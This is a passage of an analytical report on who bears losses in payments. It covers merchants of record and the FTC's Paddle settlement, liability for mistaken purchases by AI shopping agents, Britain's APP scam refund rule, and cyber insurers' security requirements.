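Stripe's retained share is harder to estimate. Its marketing says a merchant of record will "absorb the financial loss" when a customer wins a dispute, which would give Stripe a much larger retained share than Paddle. But in its guide to Managed Payments, Stripe promises only to handle disputes and doesn't say who pays the disputed amount. It charges the developer for each dispute and for tools that prevent disputes. The general financial terms in Stripe (2026), which cover any service whose own terms adopt them, also let Stripe demand a guarantee, including a personal one. If Managed Payments adopts these terms, a developer could have to pay for losses that the marketing assigns to Stripe.

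### The tech-support schemes

In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused Paddle of using its status as merchant of record to give scammers access to American card payments. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes two main schemes. Paddle settled, so no court has tested the allegations.

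PC Vark, an Indian company, ran the first scheme. It showed people false virus warnings and sold them software for $60 to $118. Buyers had to call a number to activate the software, and a telemarketer then took control of their computer and pressed them to buy repairs for hundreds of dollars more. Paddle sold over $12.5 million of the software between 2017 and 2019. It didn't process the telephone sales and took no responsibility for them. One customer got back the $118 she had paid for the software, but not the $700 she then paid over the phone.

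According to the FTC, Paddle's head of risk told its chief executive in 2018 that these phone calls were causing most of PC Vark's chargebacks. Paddle kept selling the software, which was then bringing in more than $1 million a month.

PC Vark's chargeback rate was above 1%, the card networks' limit at the time, in 16 of 17 months. But Paddle put thousands of sellers' payments through the same accounts, which made it hard for the networks to see any one seller's rate. Suppose a seller receives 10% of an account's payments and has a chargeback rate of 4%, and the other sellers have a rate of 0.5%. The account's overall rate is only 0.85%. Paddle's chief executive told the board that because it had many sellers, "it can absorb the higher chargeback rate".

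When Visa began to flag individual products by the names on card statements, Paddle changed the names so that Visa would see only one merchant. Paddle also paid for early warnings of disputes and refunded the customers before the card networks could count a chargeback. It deducted the refunds from the sellers' earnings.

In August 2018 Paddle learned that PC Vark had been impersonating the antivirus company McAfee, and that Paddle might not hold enough of PC Vark's money to cover refunds. The FTC alleges that Paddle decided to take any shortfall from PC Vark's continuing sales. Recovering losses from a seller's future earnings has a serious flaw. Paddle could get its money back only if PC Vark kept selling, so new victims would in effect pay for refunds to earlier ones.

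Paddle didn't tell PC Vark to leave until October 2018, when Paddle's overall chargeback rate was approaching the limit and it feared that Visa and Mastercard might ban it. By then it had arranged to earn a fee for referring PC Vark to another payment company. It also didn't report PC Vark to the card networks' lists of terminated merchants.

Two affiliated companies, Restoro and Reimage, ran the second scheme in nearly the same way. A Paddle employee found complaints about their false virus warnings before the companies joined in 2020. Paddle accepted them anyway, gave them a discount, and sold more than $37 million of their software by 2023. The FTC also alleges that Paddle enrolled their customers in yearly renewals without making this clear.

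In 2020 Visa and the bank Wells Fargo rejected Paddle's claim to be the merchant, because the software's developers, not Paddle, delivered and supported it. The payment company Adyen closed Paddle's account after finding more and more bad sellers using Paddle. Paddle applied to other payment companies, again calling itself a reseller.

### The settlement and Paddle's reply

In its settlement with the FTC (2025), Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and to stop processing payments for tech-support companies that use telemarketing or security pop-ups. It must screen and monitor its clients effectively. It must also report regularly on their transactions to the payment companies it uses, which should make it harder to hide a bad seller among thousands of good ones.

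At its current standard rates, Paddle would have earned roughly $3 million from the two schemes, and Reimage paid less than the standard rate. The $5 million is therefore probably more than Paddle earned in fees, but Paddle agreed to pay it about seven years after its executives discussed PC Vark's phone sales. A penalty that late is a weak deterrent for managers who may have left by then.

In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC's chairman argued that pursuing foreign scammers one at a time would use up the agency's resources and hardly reduce the number of scams, and that pursuing the companies that connect scammers to American cards could do more. This is essentially Kraakman's case for gatekeeper liability, and the PC Vark story partly supports it. Paddle did not act during many months of customer complaints, but did when it thought it might lose its own access to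 the card networks.

Paddle disagrees with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It points out that it processed none of the deceptive telephone sales, and that Restoro and Reimage were only two of its 6,000 sellers. According to Paddle, their refund rates were below the industry average and more than 90% of their customers were satisfied. Paddle says the settlement requires no material change to its business, but that it wishes it had dropped the two companies sooner. Its statement doesn't mention PC Vark.

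The satisfaction figure is weak evidence, because people who believe a false virus warning may be pleased with the software that makes it go away. Paddle also claims that fewer than 0.0001% of Restoro and Reimage customers, or one in a million, raised concerns about fraud. This is hard to believe, because the cheapest plan cost $27, so $37 million of sales means at most about 1.4 million purchases. At Paddle's rate, no more than one customer would have raised such concerns, but the FTC quotes several complaints of this kind.

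Paddle's current agreement addresses some of these problems. It bans developers from telemarketing and from using early refunds to lower a high chargeback rate without looking for the cause. The FTC had accused Paddle itself of using early refunds this way.

### Who sells to an AI agent

If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the merchant of record that sold the agent might refund the subscription but not the cost of the database. A chargeback has the same limit.

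The companies that run shopping agents have avoided becoming merchants of record for what their agents buy. Under OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the shop is the merchant of record and manages refunds and chargebacks, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight disputes. The Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google, Shopify and others, has the same rule. Under the ChatGPT Wallet terms, OpenAI neither decides nor pays for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

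It makes sense for the shop to be the merchant of record, because it knows what is in stock, can accept returns, and wants to keep its relationship with its customers. But being the seller doesn't help it much with an agent's mistakes. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series for CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology, Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. If the mugs cost $30 each, the 99 extra mugs cost $2,970. A shop that delivers 100 working mugs has done its job as a seller, and it has no control over the agent's next order.

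Another company could buy the mugs from the shop and resell them to the user. The reseller could refund the user immediately, but the shop wouldn't have to take back 99 mugs that weren't defective. The reseller would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the agent provider, so it would have a reason to look for mistakes. A simple check on quantities would catch this one.

The same reseller would probably miss the mistake in another of Stern and Greenwood's examples, in which an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for someone with a conference in Paris, Texas. The order looks normal, and a seller ordinarily sees only the order. To notice the mistake, the reseller would have to see what the user asked for, and even that might not be enough if the request just mentioned "the conference in Paris". The reseller might then need the user's calendar or the agent's conversation with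 the user, which the agent provider would have to share.

A reseller could also make it harder for card networks to find bad agents. If it put purchases by hundreds of agents through one account, an agent with many disputes could hide among the others, as PC Vark did. If the reseller owned the mugs only for a moment, Visa might not accept it as the merchant.

### A company as the customer's legal agent

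Stern and Greenwood suggest that an agent provider could also find a third company to be the customer's legal agent, much as a developer uses a merchant of record. A legal agent is a person or company, such as an estate agent, that acts for someone else. The company would have a fiduciary duty to the customer, meaning it must act in the customer's interests and avoid conflicts of interest.

A merchant of record earns a fee on each sale, while a legal agent should sometimes advise the customer not to buy. A company that did both jobs would therefore have a conflict of interest.

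A legal agent could be responsible for some mistakes for which the card networks hold the user responsible. The traveller whose AI agent booked a one-hour connection could argue that a competent travel agent would have noticed the problem. A legal agent's authorised acts bind the customer, so the traveller would still owe the airline for the ticket. However, the traveller could claim the $700 from the company.

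It would be hard for this company to promise good judgement from software that someone else runs. To keep that promise, it would need to see the user's instructions and the options the agent considered, and be able to stop a purchase. A provider that already has this information could probably do the job more cheaply. A separate company makes more sense if the provider is a start-up that couldn't pay a large claim, or if the separate company works with many providers and can compare how often their agents make mistakes.

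Stern and Greenwood's proposal is a few sentences long and doesn't cover how the company would supervise the agents or who would ultimately bear the losses. They do note that some providers may prefer to be independent contractors because a legal agent's duties are demanding. A third company would have the same reason to narrow its duties by contract. It could also demand an indemnity from the provider, which could leave it with as small a share of the losses as Paddle retains.

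They also think customers may already have a way to undo an agent's mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, lets a customer reverse some automated transactions if the system offered no way to prevent or correct an error. A contract can't remove this right. But the act refers to errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's automated system. That fits a customer who types 100 instead of 1 better than an agent that orders 100 mugs when the customer asked for one. Even where the act applies, a provider can probably satisfy it by letting customers review and correct each order before the agent pays.

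## Britain's rule that banks refund scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The legal name for this is an authorised push payment scam. Someone might send £400 for a sofa that doesn't exist, or move their savings to a "safe account" that belongs to a thief. The customer logs in, passes the security checks and approves the payment, so the bank is following its customer's instructions.

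A purchase by a misled AI agent resembles a scam payment. The customer has authorised the payment but doesn't get what they wanted, and the firms that handle it see an ordinary transaction. A fake shop could fool an agent much as it fools a person. The comparison is weaker for honest mistakes, such as the flight with the one-hour connection, because there is no thief to catch or stolen money to trace. But a misled agent may be easier to stop than a misled person, because a scam victim believes the criminal's story, while the agent's owner hasn't heard it and might spot the problem at once.

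The rule is also the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question, because it shifted scam losses from customers to payment firms on a known date.

### How the rule divides a loss

Many large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to scams, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The 17% excludes TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. Parliament then told the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make refunds compulsory for Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system. The Bank of England made similar rules for CHAPS, which carries large transfers.

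A scam victim's payment firm must normally refund the loss within five business days, but may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can recover half of what it pays from the firm where the thief had an account. On a £2,000 loss, for example, it could pay £1,900 and recover £950. The maximum compulsory refund is £85,000, so a customer who loses £120,000 could be left £35,000 short. More than 99% of refundable claims are below the maximum.

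A firm can refuse a refund if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, as Linklaters' *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed* explains. Customers must pay attention to warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a police report if asked. Firms can't apply this standard, or the £100 excess, to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves.

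The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes with sellers.

In the monitoring condition, the rule mainly raised the receiving firm's retained share, from almost nothing to half of each refund. The customer's own firm gained a large new incentive to monitor only if it had rarely paid refunds before. A member of the old code that still refunded 68% of losses could now recover half of each refund from the receiving firm, so its own share would fall to 34% of losses.

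### Refunds rose, and fraud fell at first

In the 18 months to March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost to scams that qualified for a refund, according to the PSR (2026). Frontier Economics, a consultancy the PSR hired to evaluate the policy, found that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65% on a broader measure that includes many scams the rule doesn't cover. The share still ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they record scams differently.

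It is harder to tell whether fraud fell. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and included only those reported within six months, so that recent months wouldn't look better just because some victims hadn't noticed yet. It compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before the PSR published the final rule. The regulators counted claims in their *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Its figures appear in PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

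| Figures from | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Year from October 2024, against 2023 | Value down 21%, or £73 million a year |
| FCA and PSR | October 2024 to June 2025, against a year earlier | Number of claims down about 15% |
| UK Finance | 2025, against 2024 | Value up 19% |
| UK Finance | First half of 2026, against first half of 2025 | Value up 22%, number up 25% |

Much of the disagreement about 2025 comes from late reporting. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were for scams from before the rule. UK Finance also counts international payments and larger companies.

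Late reports are a poor explanation for the figures from the first half of 2026, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, such as the missing sofa, which people usually notice fairly soon. Frontier Economics also found that the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, though the rise was mostly in small payments. But the PSR counted 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. The 21% fall is therefore good evidence about the first year, but some of it may have reversed since.

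Frontier Economics estimates that consumers gain £73 million a year. Of this, £39 million is extra refunds, which only move the loss from victims to firms. The other £34 million is money that victims would have lost and not got back if the prevented scams had gone ahead. Firms' total refund bill didn't change, because total losses fell while firms refunded a larger share of them.

### What the banks changed

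Most of the 23 firms in the evaluation said they had improved their monitoring of outgoing payments since 2023. Many also said they had added warnings about particular kinds of scam, held back risky payments, or set up specialist teams to phone customers and persuade them not to pay, which staff called "breaking the spell".

Firms also began to look harder at accounts that receive money. Criminals usually collect payments through "mule" accounts, which belong to someone else or were opened under a false identity. Firms added checks when people open accounts, watched incoming payments for signs of a mule, and sometimes froze suspicious accounts. They did less to stop money from leaving those accounts once it arrived, and sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

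After a review led by its chief executive, one firm outside the old code introduced new machine-learning models and a way to hold risky payments. It told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast. A member of the code said the rule had sped up some improvements but hadn't "fundamentally led us down a different path".

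Publicity seems to have had much less effect than liability. Since October 2023 the PSR has published figures comparing how the 14 largest banking groups handle these scams. Most of the people interviewed didn't mention the figures until asked, and there is no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly.

### How much of this the rule caused

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Bellon had such a group because only some American banks lost their liability for pollution. For the British rule, Frontier Economics looked at whether fraud fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most from refunds. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. At the five that had received the least, the rate fell by no more than 23%, and at some it didn't fall at all.

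This fits the theory that liability made firms more careful, but there are other explanations. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period often have more typical levels in the next, even without a change in the law. Some had weak controls and might have improved them anyway, since the FCA was also pressing firms about mule accounts. Frontier Economics lists other measures from the same period. The PSR extended a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the name the payer typed, though the largest banks already had it. From 30 October 2024, a new law gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments, up to 72 hours.

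The increase in refunds at firms that had rarely paid them is the easiest change to attribute to the rule. The new checks on receiving accounts are the next easiest, because even firms that already refunded their own customers said the rule had influenced these checks. The rule probably also caused some of the fall in fraud, but nobody can say how much.

Fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts had been stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most interviewees thought criminals were changing their methods. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since early 2023, so the rule is a less likely cause.

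These shifts matter a lot for whether the rule was worth its cost. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracted £39 million on the assumption that the rule caused all the growth in international scams, which gave a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. This leaves out the distress that victims avoided and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

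It also leaves out the cost of delaying or blocking honest payments, which the PSR had expected to be £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics found more friction, mainly for payments and customers that firms considered risky, but couldn't estimate its cost. The number of Faster Payments kept growing, so the controls haven't driven customers away in large numbers, though a delay can still harm individual customers, such as someone paying a house deposit.

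### The objections

Banks had warned that customers would be careless if they expected a refund. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which the PSR takes as a sign that people haven't become much less cautious. This is weak evidence, because firms say the standard is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm rejected over 25% of its cases for this reason, and others rejected none. Better evidence comes from a January 2025 survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. The rest are unlikely to take risks because of it, though this could change as more people learn about it. Firms also rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, and a few suspect there are more invented claims that they can't prove.

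Small firms worried that refunds would ruin them. At most firms in the evaluation, annual refund costs rose by less than 0.5% of revenue or fell, but three had larger increases, including one of 2.6%, which is serious for a company with thin profits. The evaluation found no clear evidence that firms had left the market or that fewer were entering it, but it covers only one year. Some of the burden is meant to fall on firms that receive a lot of scam money. Before the rule, the firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest.

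The banks' strongest complaint is that the companies whose services scams begin on don't have to pay for refunds. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) traces 66% of cases in 2025 to online platforms and 17% to telecoms networks. UK Finance also argues that refunding victims "is not stopping the fraud". The first-year results suggest that claim is too strong, but the complaint about platforms has some support. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one major platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

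The kinds of scam that have grown also support the banks' argument. According to Payment Expert (2026), losses fell in 2025 for scams that redirect a payment to the wrong person, such as fake invoices. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams rose by 35% to £437 million. A bank can check whether the name on an account matches the name on an invoice, but it can't easily check whether an advertised sofa exists. It would have the same difficulty detecting that an AI agent had bought the wrong item from the shop its user intended.

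The PSR plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting yearly data about the platforms that fraudsters use, and to publish its decision in May 2027 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). This would make the platforms' role more visible but wouldn't make them pay. In the United States, the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined in July to put the cost of such scams on banks, according to *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026).

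### The Treasury's questions about AI agents

Britain's refund rule would probably not help most users of a faulty agent. It requires a fraudulent or dishonest act, so it doesn't apply when an agent books a bad flight from an honest airline. It also doesn't cover card payments. A user would have a better case if a fake shop deceived the agent into making a bank transfer. But the rule's definition refers to deceiving "a consumer", and a bank could argue that the criminal deceived only the software.

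The user could instead try to show that the payment was unauthorised, since British firms already had to refund unauthorised payments before the scam rule. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the main question is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it, whether because the agent made something up or pursued its goal too far. The answer depends on how the Payment Services Regulations 2017's rules on consent, the payer's duty to follow the card or account terms, and who pays for unauthorised transactions apply together.

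HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which opened on 14 July, acknowledges that these regulations predate AI agents. In Question 15, the Treasury asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It doesn't propose an answer or say whether the agent provider should share the loss, as the receiving bank does in a scam. It intends to let the FCA write more flexible rules on how customers prove their identity, which could make it easier for agents to pay without a human present. Core consumer protections would stay in legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026).

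The government has its own reasons to settle the question. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that, in its plan for AI in financial services, the government describes uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption.

The consultation closed on 6 October 2026. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association expected the Treasury to respond by the end of the year, but no response appears to have come out by early December. The list of topics for the PSR's December consultation on the refund rule does not include AI agents either.

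## What cyber insurers require of their customers

Cyber insurance covers the costs of hacking and data breaches, such as restoring systems, notifying customers and settling lawsuits. Cyber insurers have spent two decades working on how to judge complicated software that belongs to someone else and keeps changing, and AI agents pose the same problem.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says officials hoped insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers.

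### Applying for cover

In spring 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers. ICS had already suffered one ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. The attackers got in with an administrator's username and password in December 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). ICS told Travelers about the attack and said it had improved its security.

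Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is the obvious remedy for a stolen password. It requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code from the user's phone. ICS's president signed a form stating that the company used MFA.

Insurers ask about dozens of other precautions. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists the twelve that matter most, and insurers may refuse to cover a company that lacks any one of them. They include encrypted, tested backups and endpoint detection, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Marsh McLennan owns Marsh, a large insurance broker, so it knows what insurers ask for.

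| Stage | What the insurer relies on | Does it check before a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The customer's answers | Rarely |
| External scan | Its own view of the customer's web and mail servers | Yes, but only what faces the internet |
| MFA, endpoint detection and backups | Mostly the customer's answers | Rarely in full |
| Price | Mainly revenue and industry | Easy to check |
| Exclusions, such as attacks by foreign states | The policy's wording | They matter only after a loss |
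| Alerts during the policy | Repeated scans | Yes, but the customer has to act on them |
| Incident response | Investigators inside the customer's network | No, the loss has already happened |

Scans avoid the problem of wrong answers, but they miss most of what happens inside a company. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) describes a choice between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it. A scan could have found an outdated web server at ICS, but it probably couldn't have shown whether administrators needed a code to log in to the internal servers. Some insurers now work with cloud companies, which can see many of their customers' security settings.

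Most insurers set the price by revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. This is a reasonable way to stay solvent, since one study that Woods and Seymour review found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else. But a price set this way gives a company no reason to install multi-factor authentication. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts for safeguards, so part of the disagreement is about how much those discounts matter.

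### Travelers v. International Control Services

In May 2022, about a month after the policy began, ICS suffered a second ransomware attack, which hit its servers. Travelers investigated and refused to pay. According to Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, Travelers alleged that ICS had claimed to use MFA for email, remote access and servers but used it only on its firewall.

Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy. On 26 August the two companies asked the court to declare it void "from its inception", with no cover for anyone's past, present or future claims, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The president who had signed the MFA form also signed their agreement. No court ruled on whether the form was false, or whether ICS had lied or misunderstood the questions. A company with MFA on its firewall might carelessly assume that this protects everything behind it.

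So ICS bore the whole loss, and anyone else harmed by the attack lost a source of compensation. The case should make other applicants more careful with the form, but it may also give insurers less reason to check answers in advance, since they can cancel a policy over a wrong one. In the monitoring condition, the insurer's retained share falls to zero whenever its investigators find a serious enough mistake.

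Data Center Knowledge's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* suggested that the case could change how insurers treat customers' statements. Three years later, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers still relied mainly on questionnaires. Trout and colleagues are much more optimistic about insurance, but they agree that customers often answer them incorrectly.

### Stricter after the losses, easier when competition returned

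An insurer's **loss ratio** is the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims. Trout puts the usual target at 40% to 60%. In 2017 cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4%, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks hit companies around the world that year.

Cyber insurance is so profitable that insurers have little reason to inspect their customers. Suppose a small company pays a premium of $10,000. At the 2017 loss ratio of 32.4%, its insurer expects to pay $3,240 in claims, so halving the company's risk would save $1,620. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues, so this insurer might keep only about $800 of the saving. That would easily pay for an automatic scan, but not for an engineer to spend a week inspecting the company's network.

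Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more expensive from 2019, and insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Marsh McLennan reports that some organisations found it almost impossible to buy cover. Insurers could therefore insist on MFA and the other controls.

Trout blames the surge mainly on the pandemic, which moved employees onto hastily arranged home connections and gave criminals new ways to trick them. Schwarcz and Wolff see the surge as proof that insurers didn't understand the risk they were insuring. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, since ransomware was already getting worse in 2019. But few people in any industry had planned for months of working from home.

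Trout and colleagues add a third cause, competition among insurers. In a soft market, where cover is cheap and insurers compete for customers, an insurer that demands MFA can lose business to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think that if reinsurers and industry bodies had pushed for minimum controls earlier, MFA would have spread sooner and the surge would have been smaller. Insurers became strict only after their customers had been attacked.

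Loss ratios later fell back to about their old level, according to Trout, and buyers regained bargaining power. The broker Aon called the market "buyer-friendly" in 2025. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, but prices hardly moved afterward. By 2026 premiums had only just reached $16 billion worldwide.

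Insurers seem to have kept requiring these controls after competition returned. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers now agree on requiring MFA and endpoint detection. Competition has probably weakened verification more, since an insurer can keep requiring MFA while asking for less proof of it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers press for quick, undemanding assessments, and that many insurers use only questionnaires because they fear losing business.

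### Do the controls prevent attacks?

In 2023, Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The answers came from its customers in the United States and Canada, Computer Weekly reported. For each security control, the analysts divided the likelihood that a company without it would report an incident by the likelihood for a company with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report an incident.

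| Control | Ratio | Companies that said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly fake phishing emails to test staff | 1.76 | 89% |

MFA was a surprisingly weak predictor of fewer incidents. Companies that used it for all three of remote access, administrator accounts and their most sensitive data were about 30% less likely to report an incident than companies that didn't, but none of these uses predicted much by itself. If ICS really had MFA only on its firewall, it had little of the protection that Travelers thought it had.

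The very high ratio for hardening comes from comparing 96% of the companies with the other 4%, which would be 40 companies in a sample of 1,000. A company that doesn't enforce its own security settings probably neglects other things as well. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so its method can't distinguish the effect of hardening from the effect of being well run. A later Marsh McLennan study looked at how thoroughly companies used each control. According to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood*, every extra 25% of computers with endpoint detection went with a 10% lower chance of a breach, but this is also a correlation.

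Woods and Seymour compared 18 studies, eleven of them from industry. Both researchers have worked for Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims are part of the evidence. They found that the most effective security measure was reducing the number of ways into a network, followed by fixing known flaws quickly. Coalition's customers were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim if they ran software that its maker no longer updates. This evidence has an advantage over Marsh McLennan's because insurers can often detect old software from outside, without asking the customer.

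The review also found that MFA cut the risk of account takeover by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts, but did little to protect whole companies in Marsh McLennan's data. One likely reason is that an attacker needs only one account without MFA to get into a company.

Another result suggests that the controls seem more effective than they are, partly because careful companies are more likely to have them. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help recover locked files, so the organisations that had it were probably better prepared in other ways, such as having working backups.

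### Separating cause from effect

Companies also buy protection because attackers have already hit them. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that didn't. In 2018 the two groups had about the same range of security products. By 2022 the attacked organisations covered 4.3 of twelve product categories on average, and the others 3.6. The 2022 figures alone could be misread as showing that having more security products makes an attack more likely.

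Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) found this misleading pattern in an official survey of Israeli businesses and tried to correct for it in *Empirically evaluating the effect of security precautions on cyber incidents*. The government had published security guidance in June 2017. The researchers took the 993 businesses that knew about the guidance and compared the 384 that said they had fully followed it with the 609 that hadn't. They reasoned that a business that followed it had probably adopted its precautions before the year covered by the survey's question about attacks.

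The businesses that followed the guidance had an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 precautions, compared with 14.7 for the others. In the year before the survey, 42% of the businesses that followed the guidance had to deal with an attack, compared with 49% of the others. That is a difference of 7 percentage points for 1.1 extra precautions, or about 6 points per precaution. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, the researchers estimated the effect at 4.7 points.

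Adopting six basic precautions, including multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and up-to-date software, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the businesses most at risk.

This is the best evidence here that ordinary controls work, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The survey also counted attacks that a business fended off, and only about a tenth of the affected businesses reported any harm. Gandal and colleagues think their method understates the benefit, because some businesses may have followed the guidance only after an attack. The method could also overstate the benefit, because a business that works through 140 pages of government guidance probably sets up its software more carefully than others with the same products.

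### Choosing careful customers or improving careless ones

Even if MFA works, an insurer that requires it may not make anyone safer. Suppose 100 companies apply for cover and 60 of them already have MFA. If the insurer accepts those 60 and rejects the rest, it will pay fewer claims, but hackers will break into as many companies as before. The number of break-ins will fall only if some of the other 40 install MFA to get the policy.

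After 2020, when insurers were strict and large clients wanted proof of insurance, some companies probably added controls because of an insurer. But none of these studies compares those companies with companies that didn't add controls for an insurer. The study of monitored drivers in American car insurance did separate the effect of monitoring from the tendency of safer drivers to sign up, and found that drivers became safer after they joined.

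Alerts during the policy are a more promising way to improve careless customers' security. An insurer that scans the internet every day can warn a customer about a new flaw within hours, and the customer may fix it before anyone attacks. Coalition found that customers with an unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Companies that ignore warnings must also be riskier in other ways, so fixing the flaw would not remove all of the extra risk.

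Cyber insurance probably doesn't create much moral hazard, because it pays for so little of the damage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that an insured company recovers only 28% of its losses in the average breach, so it still has a strong reason to take precautions such as testing its backups.

### The case against relying on insurers

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why cyber insurers failed to become the regulators that officials in 2012 hoped they would be, and why AI insurers are likely to fail in the same way.

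Cyber insurers lacked the data to tell which security controls worked best. For years, American law required companies to report stolen personal information but few other attacks, and most companies kept quiet about the rest. Insurers' own claims data didn't predict future losses well, because hackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. Insurers also couldn't tell which customers had installed controls properly, so they based premiums on each customer's size and industry instead. Companies then learned that spending money on security wouldn't reduce their premiums.

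Insurers' lawyers have often kept them from learning more from the attacks they covered. After a breach, the insurer typically supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer's job is to protect the customer from lawsuits, and a written report that the customer had ignored a known flaw would greatly help anyone suing it. Lawyers therefore sometimes prefer that investigators don't record which safeguards were in place.

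The insurer has a financial reason to go along with this. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, more than the $990,000 spent on detecting and investigating it. Keeping a damaging finding off paper may save a lot of money on one claim, but the insurer then lacks that information when it writes next year's questionnaire. In the Travelers case, the insurer did establish what had gone wrong, but there the finding helped it avoid paying.

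Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to be worse with AI. Companies rarely have to report an agent's mistakes, experts agree even less about which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for narrow uses with visible accidents, such as self-driving cars, where insurers can collect plenty of data. For other uses, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, Congress waited until 2022 to pass a general reporting law for critical infrastructure, ten years after the meeting in Washington.

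### The replies

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks it leaves out recent changes. Insurers now scan their customers continuously, and their agreement on MFA and endpoint detection shows that they can identify precautions that remain worth requiring for years. This answers only part of the objection, because scans still can't show whether a company uses MFA everywhere it should.

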